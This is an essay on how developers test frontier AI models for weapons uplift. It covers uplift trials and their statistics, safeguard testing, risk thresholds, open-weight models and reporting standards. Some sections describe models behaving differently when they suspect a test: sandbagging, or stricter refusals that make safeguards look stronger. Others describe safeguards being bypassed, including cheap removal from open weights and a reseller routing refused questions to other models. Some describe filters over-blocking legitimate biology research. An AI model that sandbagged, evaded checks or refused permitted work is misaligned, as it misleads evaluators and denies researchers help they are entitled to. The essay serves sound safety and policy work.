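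Comparing a model only with its rivals can hide gradual change. If each of ten releases is 5% better than the one before, the last is 63% better than the starting point, even though each release looks about as good as the previous one. A developer should therefore also compare its models with a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with a search engine and no AI.

The result also depends on how the developer questions the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with twelve open models by asking each model every knowledge question once, without tools. This could understate the danger, since a real user can ask follow-up questions for hours. It could also overstate it, since a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

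Many older question sets are no longer useful. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, though some hard ones still do. Models' recent gains are mostly on those hard tasks, which researchers think are the ones relevant to real-world risks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that scores can also be too high because a model saw similar questions in training.

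Newer tests have models carry out tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) had AI agents write code for laboratory robots, design DNA fragments and try to get past DNA suppliers' safety checks. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks, although the agents did less well where a task needed new reasoning rather than published knowledge.

Troubleshooting tests come closer to what an attacker would need. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "bottleneck assessment", in which experts name a skill that they think holds attackers back and the developer checks whether the model supplies it. If it doesn't, the obstacle remains, whatever other information the model can provide. This reasoning depends on the experts choosing the right bottleneck. If the model passes, it can solve the problem, but a beginner may still be unable to use its answer in a laboratory.

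### A trial with twenty people in each group

Measuring uplift directly requires a trial with people. The developer recruits volunteers who fit the threat model and randomly assigns them to use either the model and the internet or the internet alone. Graders then score the results without knowing which group each volunteer was in. The comparison group is needed because some people would have succeeded without the model.

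Suppose a developer recruits 40 novices for a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in its threat model. Two of the 20 who work without the model succeed, compared with six of the 20 who use it. The success rate triples from 10% to 30%, which sounds alarming.

Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a split at least this uneven if the model made no difference. In that case, the eight people who succeeded would have succeeded anyway, and only luck decided which group each was in. There are 76,904,685 ways to pick eight people out of 40, and in 9,040,770 of them (11.8%), two or fewer come from the group without the model. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the total is 23.5%, and the developer reports a p-value of about 0.24. Scientists usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they claim an effect.

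The trial was too small to settle the question. If the model did raise success from 10% to 30%, a trial with 20 people in each group would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. An 80% chance would require roughly 60 people in each group by the usual formula, or around 70 with Fisher's test, which is stricter.

The developer may report that the rate was three times as high with the model and that the difference was not statistically significant. It should not conclude that the model triples a novice's chances, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 13. It also should not conclude that the model gives no uplift, a more tempting mistake because the company would like that answer.

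When testing whether a model helps a weapons effort, missing a real effect is a worse mistake than reporting a false one. The 0.05 significance threshold makes sense when the main worry is a false positive, such as announcing a drug that doesn't work. A developer whose results miss that threshold should look at the upper end of the confidence interval, and then either recruit more participants or act as though the model may help.

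### What the uplift trials of 2025 and 2026 found

Three recent trials are much larger than this one or have a much broader scope. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had novices work in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) had novices solve biology problems on a computer. In Amazon's trial, volunteers wrote attack plans and experts graded them.

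| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet without AI | Eight weeks of laboratory work modelled on building a virus, with a harmless one | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without (p = 0.76) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet without AI | Eight sets of biology problems, lasting up to 13 hours | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
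| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little training | Internet search without the model | Written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |

In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI models finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off. This result offers limited reassurance because so few people in either group finished. The team had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

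Other measures in the same trial suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the others (p = 0.059). The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it still seems a better summary than "no effect".

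Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and the AI group became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models had helped. The models often recommended the wrong materials for the hardest design task. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, so it didn't test the work of setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

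The computer-based trial found a much larger effect. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 people who could program mostly did one coding task each, either with AI or without it. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it, while experts without AI scored 0.222.

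Part of this uplift comes from people copying down a good answer from the model. The AI models alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices sometimes made the results worse. The advantage disappeared in one virology exercise where both groups received the key published paper at the start. The group without AI scored 0.582 and the group with it scored 0.534. The team suspects that AI had been helping mainly by finding the right literature, though a prompting error and some refusals make that exercise harder to interpret.

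The laboratory and computer results are compatible. A computer test question already contains the technical terms and has an answer that a model can supply. In the laboratory, a beginner has to work out what went wrong, describe it properly, and then carry out the fix by hand. Computer tests therefore probably overstate the help a novice gets. But the laboratory trial used models from summer 2025, so it can't show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help.

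Amazon's trial is the best designed of the three for a release decision, because the team set its criteria in advance. Some volunteers wrote a plan with the model, some wrote one without it, and some wrote one without it and revised it with the model a day later. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The team counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

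Only the radiological plans met that standard. But experts rated the model's instructions as at least expert-level in 69% of the chemical sample, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. A developer that looked only at how expert the answers sounded would have flagged all four types. Testing only biology, as many developers do, would have missed the radiological plans, the one type where the model made a clear difference.

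The two-part requirement is strict enough that a model could fail to meet it and still be dangerous to release, for example by greatly improving existing plans without helping anyone write a new one. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the results depend on the experts' guesses about what would have worked.

### Testing the safeguards

If the model gives uplift, the developer has to find out whether its refusals and filters remove that uplift. The most common measure is the share of dangerous requests that the system refuses. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) criticises this measure as too coarse, because a system that refused every biology question would get a perfect score. The developer also needs to know how much legitimate work the system blocks. It needs to know which layer blocked each request too, or it may credit a new filter with blocking requests that an older one already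 stopped.

Testing the safeguards with ordinary users also helps. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. Many of them may never have triggered a refusal, because their questions looked like coursework, so the paper's conclusion that the safeguards barely hindered anyone may be too strong. The result does suggest that a patient user with innocent-sounding questions could get a long way in 2025.

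The same team suggests that plausible but wrong answers might deter an attacker better than a refusal, which would prompt the attacker to look elsewhere. That seems a bad idea for a public product, because a vaccine researcher who set off the filter by accident would get the same false answer and have no way of knowing it was false.

Amazon's response to its radiological result is a better example. Amazon trained the model against the kinds of request that had produced uplift, updated its content filter, and retested the model against the same criteria, which it no longer exceeded. Without the retest, Amazon would not have known whether the changes had worked. Even a good retest can't rule out that someone will later find a new way around the safeguards.

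### When the model recognises the test

All of these tests rely on the model behaving as it would for a real user, but models now often treat a prompt as a possible test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models mentioned this possibility more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

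A model that suspects it is being tested could distort a weapons assessment in two ways. It might deliberately underperform, which researchers call "sandbagging", and so look less capable than it is. It might also be more careful to refuse harmful requests, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. The suspicion alone doesn't prove that a model is doing either.

A model may behave differently during a test, and a developer can reduce this problem but probably can't remove it. The developer can write test questions in the messy style of real conversations. If a model does well on harmless laboratory problems and oddly badly on dangerous ones of the same difficulty, the gap deserves an explanation. The developer can also retrain a copy of the model on the task, and a jump in its score would suggest that the model already had the ability. Separate filters are less prone to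 the problem, because a simple classifier is much less likely than the main model to behave differently during a test.

### Comparing the results with a threshold

The developer next compares its evidence with the thresholds in its safety framework. Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 for a model that could meaningfully help with known weapons and CB-2 for one that could replace the rare experts needed for new ones. Meta uses almost the same labels for different risks. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta's CB1 covers people of low or moderate skill obtaining medium-impact weapons, and its CB2 covers highly skilled people obtaining high-impact biological weapons. Two companies' models that are both described as "below CB2" may therefore not be equally safe.

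None of these definitions contains a number, and words such as "meaningfully" let the company decide how many extra successes in a trial would count. Amazon's rule does at least set a number, a tenth of the scale, but that number is arbitrary.

The evidence is usually unclear, so developers often add safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly because of its own small trials with novices, which Zhang and colleagues describe as showing notable uplift. Google applies the same caution by setting an alert threshold below its main one. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the main one, and that Google added precautionary safeguards to it and to the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also below the main threshold.

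A good argument for the rule is that a missing filter could contribute to a catastrophe, whereas an unnecessary one annoys some biologists. The rule also stops a company from using a small, inconclusive trial as an excuse to do nothing. The invented trial with 2 and 6 successes, for example, would lead to safeguards.

The main objection is that a developer following the rule can never call a model safe. No finite amount of testing rules out every danger, so a company that takes the rule literally will add safeguards to every capable model forever. Those safeguards mostly hurt legitimate researchers. The rule also makes expensive trials seem rather pointless, since the company would add the same filter whatever the results.

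A developer could fix much of this by saying in advance how large an effect it would accept. Suppose novices succeed at a task 10% of the time with or without the model, and the developer would accept a rise of up to 10 percentage points. A trial with about 110 people in each group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger rise with 95% confidence. That would be expensive but feasible, given that Amazon recruited 527 people. The result could lead the developer to remove a safeguard. The developer would also have to defend its 10-point limit in public, which may be one reason companies prefer to stay vague about how large an effect they would accept.

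The "cannot rule it out" rule works less well at higher thresholds. Anthropic said it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and it released the public version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. If the rule applied strictly to CB-2, that uncertainty might have been enough to trigger it. A company needs to say how much doubt it will accept at each level. Otherwise it can relax the rule where following it would be burdensome.

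### What weapons experts expect

The uplift trials mostly study novices, but weapons experts tend to worry more about people who already have skills. Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, using about 150 questions. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the survey. Between 29 and 53 people answered each core question on biological weapons, 20 to 42 on nuclear weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", because it speeds up work for people who already have expertise and money, while novices still face practical obstacles.

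Several interviewees said that people who need AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice. The laboratory trial fits this fairly well, since novices with AI got a little further but still mostly failed.

The survey still only reports opinions, and experts have a mixed record of predicting what novices can do. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of novices without AI and 27% of those with it would finish the core tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of those without AI and 5.2% of those with it did. The experts had also expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the novices managed it using only the internet.

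Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on hands-on know-how as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. He is an important exception, but his case doesn't show that most people could do the same with a pathogen. How much protection the barrier gives depends mainly on how many people try. If it stops 95% of novices, probably at most one in a group of ten would get past it, but about 50 in a group of a thousand would.

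If the survey is right, developers are running their biggest trials on the people who benefit least. A trial with trained scientists would be harder to recruit for and its results would be more sensitive, but it would test the group the experts worry about.

### Open-weight models

In 2026, Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, tested several open-weight models with a team of colleagues. They found that the models' abilities were close to those of the leading hosted models, and that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

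Testing the safeguards is therefore of very little use to a developer that publishes its model's weights. The developer has to assume that an attacker will have the model without them, and should base the release decision on that version. The "cannot rule it out" rule also becomes much harsher, because the developer cannot respond to doubt by adding a filter, as a company that hosts its model can. It would have to take dangerous material out of the training data or keep the weights private.

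Most developers don't seem to assess their models on this basis. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed ways to evaluate open-weight models that account for their particular risks. They reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the approaches they checked, and most met none.

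The availability of capable open models is a poor reason not to test hosted ones. A company could say that its chatbot gives no uplift because an attacker could download something nearly as good, but every company could make the same argument by citing the others' models while all of their models improved. California's law doesn't accept this argument.

Guerra doesn't think the open models have put a biological weapon within easy reach. Getting information is one small step, she says, and an attacker would still have to obtain materials and build, test and release the agent. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she says "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". But she also says it's really hard to test the risk from beginning to end, so researchers rely on snapshots of particular steps. Her argument and the Vienna survey's both depend on the remaining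 obstacles, and researchers can't yet tell from the snapshots how long those obstacles will last.

### Releasing one model in two versions

The decision about a threshold concerns what the model can do without safeguards, while the decision to release concerns what the company will let each user do with it. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone. Organisations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Anthropic first used this arrangement in June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

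Anthropic decided that the new model had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes some of the evidence from the system card. Teams used the model for difficult research tasks, one on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare-earth elements. Thirteen of 16 participants on the virus task and 14 of 16 on the rare-earth task said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

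The enormous apparent uplift in those numbers is uncertain because they come from participants' impressions and graders' estimates, without a group that tried the tasks unaided. The model apparently helps teams produce a research plan much faster, but the plans still aren't very good. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how new its ideas were.

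thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside knows what higher number would have changed it. That is a fair criticism. If 15 working days isn't enough, Anthropic could say whether 30 would be, or whether only the feasibility score matters. Otherwise each new model will look like a small step up from the last one, and the company may never find an obvious moment to say that the threshold is behind it.

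Releasing two versions avoids an all-or-nothing choice, but it makes the filter on the public version very important. According to Help Net Security, Fable blocks most biology research tasks, and Claude Opus 5 answers them instead. The filters have hindered ordinary scientists enough that Anthropic has loosened them repeatedly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because of false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 then had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1.

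Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but the fall in blocked requests can't confirm this. If the old filter stopped 1,000 requests, of which five were dangerous, a new filter that stops 600 might catch all five or none, and the company would report a 40% reduction either way. As far as it safely can, the company should publish both the number of blocks and the share of dangerous test requests that each filter caught.

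The organisations that apply for Mythos are likely to employ skilled biologists, and according to the Vienna survey, skilled people gain the most from AI. Almost all applicants will have good reasons to use it. But its safeguards are looser for the people who could do most with it, so Anthropic relies on its verification programme to keep out the rare applicant with bad intentions, and on monitoring to detect an approved user who misuses the model. An uplift trial can show how much a malicious applicant would gain from the model, but not whether the programme would have turned them away.

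## What to publish and what to withhold

Most outsiders know only what a developer publishes about how it tested a model and why it released it as it did. A useful dual-use assessment must therefore explain the developer's reasoning in enough detail for them to find a weak step in it.

Suppose a company publishes only that its model scored 44% on a virology test. A reader would also need to know which kind of attacker the test represents, what a typical question looks like, whether the company tested the version it is releasing, how hard the testers tried to get a good score, and what virologists score on the same questions. A score of 44% is alarming if experts score 22% and the testers made one quick attempt, but fairly reassuring if experts score 80% and the testers spent two months on it. The reader also needs to know what score would have changed the company's decision. California's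 law leaves most of this to the company.

### The 28 items in STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports" (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 items that a developer should report about its chemical and biological tests. Its eight authors include staff of METR, SecureBio and Stanford University, and they revised the list after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Some items are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28.

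| Group | Items | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model behind each test; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability; an example question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed; for an automated grader, which model it was, its instructions and whether anyone compared it with other graders |
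| Elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | 3 | The exact version tested; which safeguards were on and how testers tried to get round them; the prompts, tools and computing time |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other testing conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | If people took the test, who they were, how they scored and under what conditions; if nobody did, why not, and what to compare the model with instead |
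| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; what the developer expects in the near future; how long staff had to consider the results; any notable disagreements |

A hard test can still be irrelevant, so the developer should explain why success on it would help the attacker it has in mind. It should also decide which scores would be worrying before it runs the test, since a company that sees the result first can usually find a reason to dismiss it. The developer can black out the pathogen in an example question and still show whether answering requires a textbook fact or a plan.

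The fewer questions a test has, the more luck affects the score. On a 33-question test, a model that scores 50% could easily score 17 points higher or lower on a different set of 33 questions of the same kind. The answer format also matters, because a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from models of their own family and gave them higher marks.

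The elicitation items show how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. A test shows only the least a model can do, because a patient attacker may find better prompts or add tools. A model may also score badly because it refused to answer. When SecureBio tested unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model refused so many tasks in a protein-design test that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions. SecureBio published the refusal rates, so readers can see the problem.

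A developer should normally report both average and best scores, because an attacker can ask the same question twenty times and needs only one good answer. It should also explain what its margins of error measure. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on its 322-question virology test, from at least ten runs. The 0.3 seems to describe how much the score varied between runs. If a reader treats the 322 questions as a sample of all the problems a virologist might face, the margin could be as much as 5.5 points. The smaller margin is fine for comparing two models on the same questions, but the larger one applies to claims about virology in general.

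A comparison with human volunteers can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because volunteers score badly if they have little time, poor tools or no reason to make an effort. STREAM therefore recommends that a developer report how long the volunteers had, what they could use and how the developer motivated them. A developer that can't run a human comparison can ask a panel of experts in advance which scores would worry them.

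The interpretation group covers the reasoning that leads from scores to a release decision. The developer should state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered this in advance with a credible outsider. It should predict how much better the model might get as people find new ways to use it over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months for an open-weight model. It should also state how much time its safety staff had to consider the results. Anthropic now publishes risk reports with a chapter for each threat model. Each chapter covers the threat, then the model's abilities, the safeguards, and an overall assessment. This order is sensible because a reader who disagrees with the conclusion can find the step they dispute.

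STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test itself, so a developer that honestly described a terrible test could get full marks. The first version covers only question sets and computer tasks in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues give preliminary advice on uplift trials in an appendix, but nothing specific to nuclear or radiological weapons. Several items touch on consulting outside weapons experts, but none requires a developer to name the experts or say whether they agreed. This omission matters to anyone who wants evidence that the company met both duties.

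### How three system cards scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) seem to have published the only STREAM scores so far, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. They compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. They chose these reports because they were relatively detailed, while some other companies had published too little to compare. Two analysts scored most tests independently, all three then settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object. All three analysts had helped write STREAM, the standard they were grading against.

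OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. For 16 of the 23 items that Reed and colleagues counted, at least one company at least partly met the standard in some test, and for eight, at least one met it fully. A company could therefore improve a lot by copying what its competitors already publish.

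One missing detail can change how readers understand a test result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of those comparisons is unfair to the humans, who took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, but the results still look very different from a modest improvement on the last Gemini.

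In the other example, o3 scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of the virology test, the same as OpenAI's older o1. SecureBio later gave both models its recommended version, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's version may have been too easy to separate them. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method when the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could hardly have mentioned that its version differed. OpenAI had clearly explained a similar change to another test.

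None of the companies met the remaining seven items. Reed and colleagues single out three: an example question, a full description of the elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. Companies have some reason to withhold the first two. Questions could reveal something dangerous or end up in the training data of later models, but publishing a single example with the sensitive words removed avoids most of those risks. Elicitation methods could help attackers or have commercial value, but an independent body can check them.

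There is less excuse for the third. Anthropic published thresholds for many individual tests, but not which combination of results would change its overall judgement. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may want to weigh the evidence as a whole, and suggest publishing an indicative set of results that the company could later revise. A year later, thezvi made much the same complaint about Anthropic's CB-2 decision.

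Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 system card. Some reporting has improved. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 included the human specialists' average score on the virology questions and the disagreement among its chemists. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also lists human comparisons, thresholds and details of the test set-up among Anthropic's disclosures by late 2025, though it didn't score them.

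*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much broader audit, collected about 100,000 published results on 635 AI tests of all kinds. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them. Few of these tests concern weapons, and companies may take more care over those that do. But the audit suggests that poor reporting is common across the field, which makes it harder to blame on the sensitivity of weapons research.

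### A vague claim and a checkable one

This invented passage is typical of a weak system card:

> We worked with leading biosecurity experts to test the model extensively for biological risks. It performed similarly to our previous models, and we have put robust safeguards in place.

No result could show that this is false, because the company can decide what "extensively", "in line" and "robust" mean. A checkable version, also invented, might read as follows:

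> Our main concern is small groups with undergraduate training in biology who want to produce a known biological agent. Our main test has 120 written questions about solving laboratory problems. Five virologists from two universities wrote them. Three other microbiologists graded the answers without knowing whether a person or the model had written them, and all three gave the same mark on 84% of answers. The appendix has a typical question with the organism blacked out. We tested a copy of the release version without its refusals or filters. Four staff spent six weeks improving the prompts, and the model could search the web. Over ten runs it averaged 41% (95% interval 32% to 50%, allowing for the choice of questions). Eighteen people with doctorates in microbiology, who had eight hours and the internet but no AI, averaged 46%. Before testing, we told Britain's AI Security Institute that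 we would rule out dangerous help only if the top of the model's interval was below 35%. The top was 50%, so we are releasing the model with biology filters. Two of our nine assessors wanted another month of testing. Three outside biologists had access to the model for 20 business days. Two agree with this summary, and one thinks it understates how much the model helps trained scientists.

This version is about 200 words longer, and critics can now find plenty to object to. The 35% limit may be too generous. Written questions don't test whether a beginner could carry out the answers, and an attacker might spend more than six weeks prompting the model. It also needs a companion passage on the safeguards that gives the share of dangerous requests the filters caught. But readers can see that the model is nearly as good as the specialists, which the vague version did not show, and nothing in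 this version would help anyone make a weapon.

### Information hazards and reporting tiers

The material behind a published summary of a dual-use assessment is more dangerous than the summary. An attacker could learn what to use the model for from a list of the questions it answers best, and how to get those answers from the testers' prompts. The list and the prompts are both information hazards. Publicity can also create an attention hazard by giving people an idea they might not have had or taken seriously. A company creates one if it names the chatbot with the weakest safeguards, even if it reveals nothing technical.

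The usual answer is to publish in tiers, giving more detail to readers who need it and whom the developer has reason to trust. The industry's scheme for biology is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies. It uses an asterisk to mark items whose tier may depend on the evaluation results.

| Tier | Readers | What they get |
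|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question and field; broad methods; who took part; models tested*; example tasks*; how the team analysed the data*; main findings*; limitations; full methods and results for public tests |
| 2 | Trusted networks, including government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Full threat models*; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results*; how testers enhanced the model* |
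| 3 | The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, government | Specific weaknesses in the model*; training data; private question sets |

The middle tier groups readers who need different information. Suppose testers find a trick that gets past a model's biology filter in 12 of 50 attempts. The company could tell the public the success rate and that it has fixed the problem and retested. Other developers need to know roughly what kind of trick it was, because their filters may have the same fault, but they don't need the dangerous answers it produced. Vetted researchers could see edited transcripts once the fix is in place. A government evaluator may need everything immediately to judge how serious the answers were. The Frontier Model Forum allows a company to share a weakness more widely after fixing it or after a set time, such as 12 months.

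The Forum and STREAM agree on many points, including publishing an example question with sensitive words removed. They differ most on elicitation. STREAM expects the developer to publish its prompts, tools and computing limits unless they are sensitive, while the Forum would keep most of this within trusted networks. The Forum notes that many experts disagree with it, and suggests that companies might at least publish the hours they spent. That seems a reasonable minimum, because it would show readers how hard the testers tried without helping attackers.

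The Forum's recommendation to keep the detailed methods of uplift trials private or within trusted networks is harder to defend. The teams that ran the three trials of 2025 and 2026 published their designs, numbers and limitations, and outsiders have learned a lot from them. Hong and colleagues could publish this much partly because their volunteers worked with a harmless virus. A trial with more dangerous content might need more secrecy, but that would justify withholding particular details, not the whole method.

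Some experts consulted by the Forum think a company should publish more when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense because examples of the model's failures give an attacker very little if it really can't help, and outsiders need the evidence most when a company uses the claim to justify weaker safeguards. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the details are more dangerous and the company has already accepted that the model needs protection.

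### How Microsoft shared a dangerous result

Microsoft used tiered access for research that outsiders could verify only by seeing dangerous data. In late 2023, researchers led by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, found that AI protein-design software could alter dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' safety checks missed them. They tested this on computers and did not make the proteins.

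Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) took an early paper to a workshop on AI safety. According to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council told them they probably didn't want to distribute it. They then worked confidentially for ten months with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop fixes, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until a patch exists. *Science* published the study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in October 2025.

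Government agencies, biosecurity bodies and policy experts disagreed over how much the paper should reveal. Some wanted everything public so that other researchers could repeat the work, while others wanted restraint. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the compromise was to give the data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, which sorts the material by how dangerous it is. Researchers apply to IBBIS with their identity, employer and intended use, and an expert committee reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

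Frontier developers could copy much of Microsoft's arrangement with IBBIS. The company that did the research doesn't decide who may check it, so it can't turn away critics. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, so Microsoft can't threaten to stop paying. Under the agreement, data can be released once the danger has passed, and the archive goes to another trusted body if IBBIS closes. A developer could deposit its private test questions, the model's answers and the graders' notes in the same way.

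But Microsoft had found a flaw in screening software that suppliers could patch before publication. Frontier developers may lack that advantage, because a model's knowledge of biology has no equivalent patch, though a developer can add filters. Delaying publication also protects people only to the extent that suppliers install the patch. Microsoft reported in 2025 that the patches had spread globally, but its *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) describes most DNA screening as still voluntary and uneven.

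### When secrecy hides weak testing

Tiered reporting gives a company an excuse to hide embarrassing results, just as OpenAI's right to approve what its assessors publish does. McCaslin and colleagues point to companies in other industries that used selective evidence to support safety claims, including the drug company Merck, which they say obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years. AI companies have a similar incentive to report selectively.

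A reader can test the security excuse by asking what an attacker would gain from each missing item. Very few of the 28 STREAM items would be dangerous to publish. The number of questions, the graders' qualifications, the error margins, the hours of testing and the number of days between the results and the release are all harmless. A company that leaves these out for security reasons is either careless or hiding something. The excuse is much more believable for full threat models and successful prompts.

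SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that an outsider can publish an unflattering result safely. The OpenAI model refused 66% of the high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%, and it correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. These figures create a small attention hazard because they suggest that about a third of high-risk prompts get through. But they don't reveal which ones, and they give OpenAI a public reason to improve.

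McCaslin and colleagues propose attestation for details that really are dangerous. The company gives these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the system card carries a statement from that body. Under STREAM's rules, the company then loses no marks for withholding them. This is a good answer to the objection, but an attesting body that hopes to test the next model has the same reason as a paid consultant to avoid displeasing the company. The obvious American candidate, the federal testing centre, no longer publishes its research.

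A company could also ask for attestations and print only the favourable ones. It should announce in advance which body will attest and to what, so that readers will be suspicious if a statement is missing. The body should state what material it saw, how long it had, whether it agrees with the company's conclusion, and what it asked for and didn't get. SecureBio publishes the principles it follows in every assessment, and these build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers can use principles like these to judge an attestation when they can't see the evidence.

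### Reporting misuse after release

An assessment published on release day is partly a forecast of who will misuse the model and whether the safeguards will stop them. The developer can check that forecast only by monitoring how people use the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes five cases of scientists using Claude for biology that could have supported weapons development. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published similar evidence before.

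| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| A grant application for work that could have made the chikungunya virus more harmful | The biology filter blocked the requests. A reselling service used by dozens of researchers then sent refused questions to other companies' models |
| Planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Filters confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models for several weeks |
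| A grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
| An atlas of animal venoms and software to optimise them | Largely unimpeded |
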